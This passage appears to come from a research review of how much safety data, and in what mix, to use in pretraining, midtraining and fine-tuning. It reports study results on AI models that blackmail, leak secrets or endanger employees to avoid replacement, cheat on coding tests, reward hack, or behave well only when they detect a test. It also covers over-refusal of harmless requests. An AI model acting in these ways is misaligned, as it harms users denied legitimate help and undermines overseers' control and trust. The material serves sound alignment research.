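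This seems to contradict Meta's finding that larger models balance the two rates better, but the training data differed. Meta included borderline examples and adjusted the mixture for each model size, while Si and colleagues gave every model the same 10% share of refusals and no borderline examples. If a large model needs fewer refusals to learn to refuse, 10% may have been too much for it. They tested only one share, so it is unclear whether a lower one would have helped.

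Si and colleagues also trained the models on refusals that begin with a written reason. They report that larger models then had fewer false refusals, but their results support a weaker claim. With reasons written by GPT-4, the false refusal rate on XSTest fell more in the largest model than in the smallest in six of the seven families. The largest model still had a higher rate than the smallest in five families on XSTest and in all seven on OR-Bench.

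### Needing less and tolerating more

Meta's result is about how much safety data a model needs, not how often it can see the same examples. A model that needs less safety data could still be harmed after fewer repetitions. The refusal results suggest this for false refusals, but Si and colleagues varied only model size and whether refusals included reasons, not the number of passes.

If the safety corpus used in pretraining stays fixed, a developer can lower its weight as models grow and still repeat it the same number of times. Suppose the corpus has 50 million tokens, each model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, and the developer wants 20 passes over the corpus.

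| Parameters | Training tokens | Weight needed for 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 1% |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 0.01% |

Two experiments suggest that the weight in the table stays large enough for larger models to learn from the rare data. In Gu and colleagues' measurements on invented biographies, a tenfold larger model could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. The weight falls only tenfold at each step, so it would fall more slowly than the frequency needed for learning. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors took about the same number of documents at every model size, which suggests the same for a single behaviour. Nobody has tested this with ordinary safety data, and the largest model in either experiment had 13 billion parameters.

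Li and colleagues recommend choosing the repetition count on a small model with the same number of tokens per parameter as the larger one, because a count that is safe for the small model should also be safe for the larger one. Their evidence is about loss on the repeated kind of text, so it doesn't justify choosing a refusal mixture on a small model. The mixture that made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refuse 47% of harmless OR-Bench requests made the 70-billion-parameter version refuse 71%. A developer who tunes refusals on a small model would need to measure false refusals again on the full-size model, and may have to lower the share of refusals or add borderline examples.

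## Safety documents added in pretraining and midtraining

Developers can influence a model before it trains on any refusals by adding documents about AI conduct to pretraining or midtraining. Unlike the repetition experiments, experiments with these documents measure the effect of the weight given to real safety data. At a weight of about 1%, the documents greatly changed how models answered questions similar to the documents, and reduced general ability slightly and inconsistently. Their effect on other behaviour has been much weaker, except where models later trained on demonstrations of the same principles.

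### Documents about well-behaved AI at a weight of 1%

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of Tice and colleagues' 4,174 test scenarios from articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic training documents matched only the article scenarios, so the textbook scenarios test whether what the model learned from them carries over to new situations.

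The main comparison used four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first trained on ordinary web text, including text about AI. For the second, a keyword filter for text about AI removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

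| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios shows that the model had not just memorised answers. It is weaker evidence that the model behaves well in general, because a single model wrote both sets of scenarios, in the same two-choice format and on shared themes such as deception and seeking power.

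Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. The model trained on good examples got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch in subject, since their documents were about AI systems escaping control, while the safety examples in fine-tuning were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language.

The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their weight. In a separate experiment, the team used fiction for 1–2% of midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to add a loyal AI companion. The stories worked far less well than the scenario documents. Most of their text is plot and scenery, and they look much less like the test, so either difference could explain the result.

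### Thousands of documents per scenario, with almost no repetition

Tice and colleagues generated an average of 2,815 documents about good conduct for each article scenario, or roughly 7.5 million in total. They don't report repeating any of them, which fits the earlier estimate that *r* was about 1. The only repeats in the filtered corpus were of generic text. The filter left 453.5 billion tokens for a 500-billion-token run, so the team repeated some pages, for an average *r* of 1.1.

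Each document appeared about once, but each scenario appeared about 2,800 times in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li would count these as about 2,800 exposures, well beyond the 1,000 at which storage of a fact levelled off. The result therefore applies to a developer who writes enough new text to fill 1% of the mixture, but it may not hold for one who fills the same 1% by repeating a small corpus.

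Fewer documents might have been enough. Misalignment rates usually reached their final level early in midtraining, and the remaining documents changed little.

### The cost to general ability

The team tested the fine-tuned models on seven benchmarks. The scores below are percentages. The last column is for a model trained on the same documents after the filter removed other text about AI from its training data.

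| Benchmark | No documents | Throughout training | Midtraining only | Short extra stage | Throughout, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 | 53 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| GSM8K (word problems in mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 | 24 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 | 66 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
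| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

The average benchmark score fell by 2 to 4 points, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal safety tax. But when the safety documents were included throughout training, scores on ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. PIQA offers two options per question, so a score of 55% is barely better than guessing.

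The documents may not have caused those drops. With filtered data, the same documents left ARC Easy and PIQA almost unchanged, but GSM8K fell by 11 points. If the documents harmed the model's capabilities, roughly the same benchmarks should fall each time. The drops also can't be explained by the documents displacing generic data, because the team added them on top of the full 500 billion generic tokens.

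Random variation between runs could also explain the differences, but the experiment can't measure it because the team trained only one model per condition, each taking about 20,000 GPU-hours. Adding the documents throughout training also changed the order of the rest of the data. The safest reading is that making such documents 1% of the data lowers scores by between zero and a few points on average, with no reliable estimate for any single ability.

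Other experiments also found small drawbacks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about an AI's rules or motives. It reports almost no change on MMLU, slightly worse instruction following and somewhat more false refusals.

### Adding the documents only at the end

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents later in training, using 500 million tokens of them, a tenth of the amount used in pretraining alone. One model was trained on them during midtraining, at a weight of 1%. Another was trained on them in an extra 1-billion-token stage after midtraining, where they made up half the data. The table shows how often the models made misaligned choices on the article scenarios. For the last column, the prompt told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

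| When the model saw the documents | Document tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra stage only | 500 million | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Documents added late, in midtraining, look best before fine-tuning, but the ranking changes afterwards. The midtraining-only model's advantage over the model without documents shrinks from 39 points to 11, or to 20 if the prompt reminds the model of its role. A developer who compares mixtures before fine-tuning could therefore pick the wrong one.

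The extra stage kept about 90% of the benefit with one eleventh of the text. It used the same documents as the midtraining run, so concentrating them at the end seems to have helped. Wei and colleagues' models similarly remembered text best when it came late in training. But the extra stage changed the timing and also raised the documents' weight from 1% to 50%, and there was again only one run of each kind. The clearer advantage is practical, since a stage of 1 billion tokens adds about 0.2% to the length of training, so a developer can try several weights on a finished base model.

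### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the method on a model similar in size to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one model on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (340 million tokens), with no other data mixed in. They trained a second on the same amount of text about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

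On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the first experiment, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. All three models scored much higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which left less room for improvement.

The effect mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. Seven sets of chat tests included deception in contexts drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and blackmail by a model facing replacement. On five of them, the models trained on good examples scored about the same as those trained on bad examples. Those trained on good examples did better on blackmail, while those trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. In the agent tests, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

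Scores on a test of graduate-level science and a test of competitive programming also did not differ significantly. The model was stronger than the one in the earlier benchmark table, so this is better evidence that such documents do little harm to general ability, though there was again only one run per condition.

### Why the effect did not carry over

OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. This probably isn't the main reason, because that was about two thirds of the amount that worked in the earlier late-stage runs, and it did change the multiple-choice answers.

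Reinforcement learning is a more plausible cause. The first experiment didn't use it, and scores on almost all of the chat tests improved during OpenAI's reinforcement learning, whichever documents the model had read. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that the choice of later training matters a lot. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, a model midtrained on a set of rules followed them only 8 points more often than a control model, a much smaller gap than after supervised fine-tuning. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the rules from their midtraining documents and then broke them.

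But reinforcement learning doesn't always remove the effect. The same work cites Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), in which training on documents about Claude's constitution improved conduct in unfamiliar agent tests, and the gains could persist through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's own test, the multiple-choice differences also survived that training, although no consistent difference remained elsewhere.

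The effect was largest on scenarios that had matching documents, smaller on the textbook scenarios, and inconsistent in chat and agent tests. The similarity between the tests and the documents explains this pattern better than the amount of safety data or reinforcement learning, which were the same for every test.

The lack of safety training could also matter. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so no later training taught the model to act on them.

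### Documents combined with demonstrations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add that missing step. They midtrain a model on varied documents that discuss a model spec (a developer's written description of how a model should behave) and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the behaviour.

In a small experiment, documents determined how two 8-billion-parameter models generalized from the same demonstrations. Both models were trained on identical conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

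They then tested safety behaviour in 32-billion-parameter models. In the test, the model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, so it did not cover this kind of situation. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| Model | Starting rate | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Spec documents plus demonstrations |
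|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These averages come from four training runs. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result, which supports the view that OpenAI's test lacked a necessary step. But for Qwen3, demonstrations with written reasoning had already removed most of the problem, so the documents added only 7 points.

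Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the spec documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding the documents let Qwen2.5 reach the same results with about 40 times fewer demonstrations. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. Midtraining documents could therefore replace a good deal of upweighting in fine-tuning for developers with few demonstrations.

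The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. On Qwen3, both methods approached zero misalignment, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. This comparison also used only one training run per setting.

Better documents helped even when the number of tokens stayed the same. With a spec that only listed rules, Qwen2.5 misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules cut it to 2%.

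### How the effect grows with dose

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tests the widest range of doses, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world, and can either pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that allocates work by fixed rules. After midtraining on documents about the charter, each model trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both approaches led to the same choice. The table shows how often each model then followed the charter when the two approaches led to different choices. The figures in brackets are for control models that were midtrained only on unrelated text.

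| Midtraining tokens | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion | GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% (21%) | – | – |
| 5 million | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | – |
| 19 million | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | – |
| 50 million | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | – |
| 190 million | – | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | – | – | 89% |

One million tokens had no effect, but for the two larger Gemma models the effect then grew with dose up to the largest tested. For GLM-4.5-Air, increasing the dose from 190 million tokens to 1 billion did not improve results. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no effect at any dose up to 50 million tokens. Most results come from a single training run, and the controls for the 27-billion-parameter model alone range from 26% to 43%, so a ten-point difference is weak evidence of a real effect.

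A few contradictory demonstrations could undo all of this. When 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) showed the assistant violating the charter by choosing the cheaper crew, GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The rate was still only 17% with a billion tokens of charter documents. The model could still explain and endorse the charter as well as before, so a developer who only asked it about its rules would have missed the change.

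Demonstrations had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Adding 164 that favoured the charter raised the 12-billion-parameter control model's rate from 22% to 65%, the same rate that 50 million tokens of documents had produced. If the fine-tuning data contradicts the documents, upweighting the documents is unlikely to help, and cleaning up the fine-tuning data would probably help far more.

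The documents were also less useful for rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. On two such rules, charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate from 19% to 53%, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's from 26% to 37%. This gain shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples in the documents with general descriptions of the same length.

### When to introduce safety data

Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* introduces safety data from the start of pretraining. It turns some harmful web pages into refusals and moral lessons, rewrites others to explain why their content is dangerous, and inserts a warning tag at points throughout harmful text. When the model is in use, a search procedure called SafeBeam can discard answers that seem likely to lead to that tag. Because the method converts pages the developer already has, it increases the weight of safety data without repeating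 any.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses the same data to test when to add it. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added the safety data at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text rated safe.

The best time to start adding safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started 20% or 60% of the way through training complied with the fewest harmful requests. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, which often weakens safety training, the model that started at 20% was safest under ordinary sampling.

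Starting later also meant using less safety data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. But more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

The safety data did not appear to harm general ability. Average benchmark accuracy was 37.2% for the model that received the safety data earliest and 36.1% for the model that never received it. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which the two models scored 12.7% and 6.0% respectively, probably because the rewritten pages kept facts that a safe-only corpus leaves out. Starting early also slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

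Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of when safety data is added from the effect of how much is added in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of their pretraining documents, judging the content by a written constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the mixture. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens, another on the same reflections only at the end of pretraining, and a third on them at both times.

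Early reflections improved the model's values more than late ones. The model trained on reflections throughout followed the constitution more closely and chose the risky option less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Late reflections did not improve those choices. The advantage of the model trained on reflections throughout was 19 points on the dilemmas, compared with about 4 points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments could underestimate the value of starting early. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

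Tice and colleagues' late documents may have worked despite this because their scenarios closely matched the training text. Adding documents late may be enough to teach behaviour that resembles them, while broader values need more time. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers were written in the same voice as the reflections, which also suggests that documents need matching demonstrations.

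The model that saw the reflections twice is the closest thing to a test of repeating safety data in pretraining. It did about as well as the early model on values and as well as the late model at resisting jailbreaks. The second pass caused no obvious harm, but its benefit could come from its timing rather than the repetition. Minder and colleagues saw a small drop in general ability in both 3-billion-parameter models that trained on reflections at the end. This drop did not appear in the smaller models and may have been due to chance.

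They also tested the model Maini and colleagues released, which refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their own variants. When they fine-tuned that model's base version on their own data, the rate fell to 17.3%, though the model became less resistant to attacks. Most of the released model's false refusals therefore seem to come from its fine-tuning, not from the safety data in its pretraining.

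### Whether models believe the documents, and whether they can backfire

A model may learn to treat synthetic documents as a separate genre that describes invented AI systems and is irrelevant to itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens. The documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to score well) as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned if it later learned to cheat, but they failed.

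In the charter experiments, models could recite the rules and even use them in their reasoning, but did not always act on them. This suggests a narrower problem than disbelief. The spec documents did change behavior in an unfamiliar agent test once the model had also trained on demonstrations. Models seem to learn the content of these documents, but whether they use it depends heavily on later training.

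Documents about good conduct could also backfire by describing the bad conduct that the AI avoids. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites evidence that models can miss negations in synthetic documents, so a model might learn the bad action and overlook that the AI rejected it. This doesn't seem to have happened in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Their documents explained why the AI avoided the bad option, and training on them still sharply reduced misaligned choices.

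Documents about misbehaving AI sometimes reduced misalignment. After fine-tuning, the model trained with these documents throughout took the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to recognise and train away. When the same documents were added late in training, the rate after fine-tuning was higher, at about 45%.

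OpenAI found something similar. Both kinds of document led to chat scores at least as good as the baseline's on every test. Its researchers suggest that training on text about alignment, in any form, may make the subject more prominent to the model. They also say the documents might teach a model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, which none of these experiments rules out.

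Documents about well-behaved AI also offer little protection against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on subtly bad medical, financial and sports advice. All of them became broadly misaligned, and the one trained on 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI was not consistently better than the others. Harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions generally left the models' misalignment rates unchanged.

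## Refusal examples in fine-tuning and the rise of false refusals

A few hundred refusal examples in fine-tuning can make a model much safer. When refusals take up too much of the mixture, the model starts refusing harmless requests, usually before its benchmark scores fall. The rate of these false refusals depends at least as much on the rest of the mixture as on the number of refusals, especially on whether the rest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. These results come from real safety data.

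### Two dose experiments from 2023

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Without any safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, started to fall with only 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the mixture. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2% to 5%, reduced it substantially.

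With 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the fine-tuning data, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as one asking how to kill weeds. Its scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than half a point. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

Meta ran a larger experiment in the same year for its Llama 2 chat models. It trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose steeply with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. False refusals increased, but even with all 100,000 safety examples the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline requests, such as one for the recipe of a sweet called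 Christmas Crack.

The maximum share of safety data was almost the same in both experiments, at 9% and 10%. The models and training data differed, but the test prompts must account for much of the gap between false refusal rates of 0.05% and more than 50%. A developer could see almost no false refusals in everyday conversations and still have a model that wrongly refuses most questions about killing weeds.

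### When benchmark scores fall too

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found an apparent exception to this pattern. They trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, either alone or with 12,000 ordinary instructions. Some runs updated all the model's parameters, while others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones.

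| Training | Violation rate, WildJailbreak | MMLU (academic knowledge) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 54% | 46% | 69% |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.05% | 9% | 33% | 66% |
| All parameters, with ordinary instructions | 15% | 63% | 42% | 65% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 53% | 46% | 68% |

Training all parameters on safety data alone cut the MMLU score to 9%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing at random would score about 25%, and the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Mou and colleagues read the output of such models and found that they frequently refused harmless instructions. Much of the drop could therefore be due to false refusals rather than lost knowledge.

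The training also seems to have reduced some abilities. Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its MMLU score after the same training, but its MATH-500 score fell from 71% to 60%, and adding ordinary instructions recovered only one point.

Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA training on safety data alone offers the best balance of safety and ability. But their comparison does not include the false refusal rate, which other LoRA experiments suggest could be high. *Safety for Whom?* used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of requests for political persuasion. After four passes, the average violation rate on three general safety tests had fallen from 26% to 0.1%, while the false refusal rate on XSTest had risen from 2% to 74%. The model had learned to refuse requests far outside politics, the only subject of the fine-tuning data.

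*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* also used LoRA, so the evidence that false refusals appear first is strongest for LoRA training and for mixtures that, like Llama 2's, consist mostly of helpful examples.

### How borderline examples move the boundary

If a model's safety data contains only refusals, training on it doesn't penalize the model for refusing too much. Every dangerous-sounding request in that data is dangerous, so the wording predicts the right answer as well as the user's intent does. Borderline examples pair dangerous-sounding requests with helpful answers, which makes wording a worse predictor than intent.

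A rough calculation shows why their number matters. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 refusals and 100 borderline examples, and the model has learned to recognise dangerous-sounding wording but not intent. Its loss is lowest if it refuses such requests with a probability of 1,000/1,100, or 91%, so it will refuse most of the harmless ones. Its average loss on the choice between refusing and helping is then

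−0.91 × ln 0.91 − 0.09 × ln 0.09 ≈ 0.30 nats

With 1,000 borderline examples, a model that can't recognise intent does best by refusing half the time, and its loss rises to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Learning to recognise intent would remove this loss in both cases, so it would reduce the loss per example more than twice as much with the equal mixture. Ordinary instructions don't enter the calculation because they don't sound dangerous. This fits the Llama 2 results, in which 900,000 helpful examples kept false refusals rare on ordinary requests but not on borderline ones. Meta included borderline examples in fine-tuning for Llama 3 the following year.

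Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested an equal mixture directly. They gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B 5,000 jailbreak prompts, sampled 64 answers to each, and used three judge models to identify harmful answers. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced harmful answers in some samples but not all, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers for training.

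They then trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, with or without an equal number of borderline examples. The borderline prompts used the role-play and hypothetical framing typical of jailbreaks but asked for something harmless. The table gives false refusal rates on two test sets of borderline prompts and on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training data | Violation rate, WildJailbreak | Borderline, WildJailbreak | Borderline, WildGuardMix | Ordinary, WildGuardMix |
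|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 84% | 80% | 32% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 79% | 74% | 36% |
| Hardest half and borderline | 5.1% | 49% | 51% | 14% |
| Random half and borderline | 7.9% | 30% | 40% | 17% |

Without borderline examples, training on about 1,200 harmful prompts raised false refusals from around 20% to between 74% and 84%. The model saw each prompt only once, so false refusals can rise sharply without repetition. The difficulty of the prompts wasn't the main cause either, since training on a random half raised false refusals nearly as much. Training on the same number of ordinary prompts raised the two false refusal rates on borderline prompts by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

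Equal mixing undid between about half and 86% of the increase in false refusals, depending on the test and the choice of harmful prompts, and added 3 to 5 percentage points to the violation rate. Using a random half of the harmful prompts undid more of the increase than using the hardest half, but it also raised the violation rate more. The model trained on the random half falsely refused 30% of WildJailbreak's borderline prompts, the same rate as a control model trained for equally long on ordinary prompts. Its violation rate on WildGuardMix's harmful prompts was 4.4%, up from 3.2% before any of this training. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model showed the same tradeoff, with more false refusals.

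Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also settled on an equal mixture in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 borderline ones. One model writes each borderline request by making a harmless request sound more dangerous until a safety classifier flags it, while another checks that it is still harmless. The answers help with the harmless part and avoid or redirect anything risky.

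They compared the mixture with 2,400 examples of each kind alone, using a Llama 3.1 model with no earlier safety training. The rates below are averages over six tests with harmful requests and five with harmless ones.

| Training data | Violation rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2% | 56% |
| Equal mixture | 4% | 28% |
| Borderline examples only | 27% | 18% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with borderline ones halved the false refusal rate and added only 2 points to the violation rate. Replacing the other half cut the false refusal rate by another 10 points but raised the violation rate by 23 points. The best ratio is probably somewhere in the middle, but three mixtures are too few to locate it.

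### How much generic data to add

Borderline examples address requests that sound dangerous. A model can also learn to refuse by default if refusals make up most of a training stage, and including ordinary instructions should help prevent this. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) measured the effect in a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 291,223 ordinary instructions, then gave it a short safety stage that combined refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and generic data.

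The team discovered the problem by accident. Starting from a mixture with about 49% generic data, they expanded the set of harmful requests used to generate refusals from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 examples. They left the generic data at 200 examples, so its share fell to 10.6%. False refusals nearly doubled, to 17 of 34 test requests. In the next version, they kept all the refusals but raised the generic data to 1,700 examples, nearly half of the mixture, and false refusals fell to 8 of 34. The number of refusals hadn't changed, so the balance between refusals and other data was the more likely cause. The model also became slightly less safe, refusing 14 of 16 harmful requests instead of all 16.

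They then varied the share of generic data across six training runs, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed. The counts below follow from their percentages and combined scores.

| Share of generic data | Share of refusals | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 20% | 68% | 16 | between 5 and 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
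| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

Menezes and colleagues recommend about 40% generic data and describe a best range of 40% to 50%. The fall from 11 false refusals to 2 is fairly convincing, but the rise at 60% is probably noise. Their final model, trained on almost the same mixture as the 50% run, made 4 false refusals instead of 2, a difference as large as the rise at 60%. Adding generic data also made the safety stage more than twice as long, which could explain some of the improvement. On larger tests, the final model refused 97% of 218 harmful requests and wrongly refused 9% of 184 harmless ones.

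These shares look high next to those in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where refusals caused serious trouble at 9% of the mixture. One reason for the difference is that Manacá was trained for three passes on ordinary instructions before the safety stage, so refusals made up only about 0.5% of the examples across both stages. The tests were also different, and Manacá's safety stage included helpful answers to sensitive requests. A developer who copies a ratio from another project therefore needs to know whether it describes all of fine-tuning or only a final safety stage.

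Mou and colleagues tried a similar range while updating all parameters. They combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 ordinary instructions, so the share of safety data fell from 50% to 17%. More ordinary instructions preserved more of the models' general ability but reduced the safety gain. In the earlier table, Llama's violation rate on WildJailbreak with 12,000 ordinary instructions was 15%, hardly better than the 18% it started with. The gain held up better on another set of jailbreaks, where the rate fell from 11% to 3%.

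The choice of generic data also mattered. Of the three datasets that Mou and colleagues tried, the one that best preserved general ability gave the smallest safety gain. *Safety for Whom?* added about 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers to about 32,000 refusals. The false refusal rate on XSTest was 15% when another model wrote the answers. It fell to 5% when Qwen3-8B wrote them itself and a classifier checked that they weren't refusals, though unsafe answers rose modestly.

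### Adding more safety data of the same kind

Once a model has a few thousand safety examples, adding many more of the same kind may change little. Li, Yu and colleagues compared three published datasets with random 2,400-example samples of each. The two TRIDENT datasets contain harmful requests with safe answers, while WildJailbreak also includes borderline examples. The table gives average rates for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5-9B.

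| Dataset | Examples | Llama violation rate | Llama false refusal rate | Qwen violation rate | Qwen false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2% | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2% | 49% | 3% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 3% | 48% | 4% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 3% | 51% | 4% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 18% | 37% | 10% | 33% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 11% | 29% | 10% | 28% |

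Training on 8 to 11 times as much data from the TRIDENT datasets changed false refusals by 5 points or less, with increases in some cases and decreases in others. Most of the rise in false refusals had already occurred within the first 2,400 examples. With WildJailbreak, the full dataset reduced false refusals in both models, probably because it added borderline examples as well as harmful ones.

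Li, Yu and colleagues report that their own 2,400 examples gave the best combined score in both models. That score gives violations and false refusals equal weight, which a developer might not want. With those examples, Qwen's false refusal rate was only 16%, but its violation rate was 10%, more than three times the rate with all of TRIDENT-Edge.

Adding safety data can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation. This kind of fine-tuning often weakens earlier safety training. They then tried adding one safety example from either BeaverTails or Aegis, both public datasets, for every 100 task examples. The table shows violation rates averaged over the seven tasks.

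| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Random sample | 59.2% | 7.5% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Refusals balanced across categories | 27.9% | 6.0% | 22.7% | 5.7% |
| Refusals chosen by *DataRx* | 13.7% | 4.3% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

A random 1% from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's violation rate, while the same amount from Aegis cut it by more than half. Zhang and colleagues blame noise in BeaverTails. The dataset labels its answers for safety, and a random sample could include harmful ones, which would train the model to comply. The category-balanced and *DataRx* samples contained only refusals, so some of their advantage over random sampling must come from excluding other answers.

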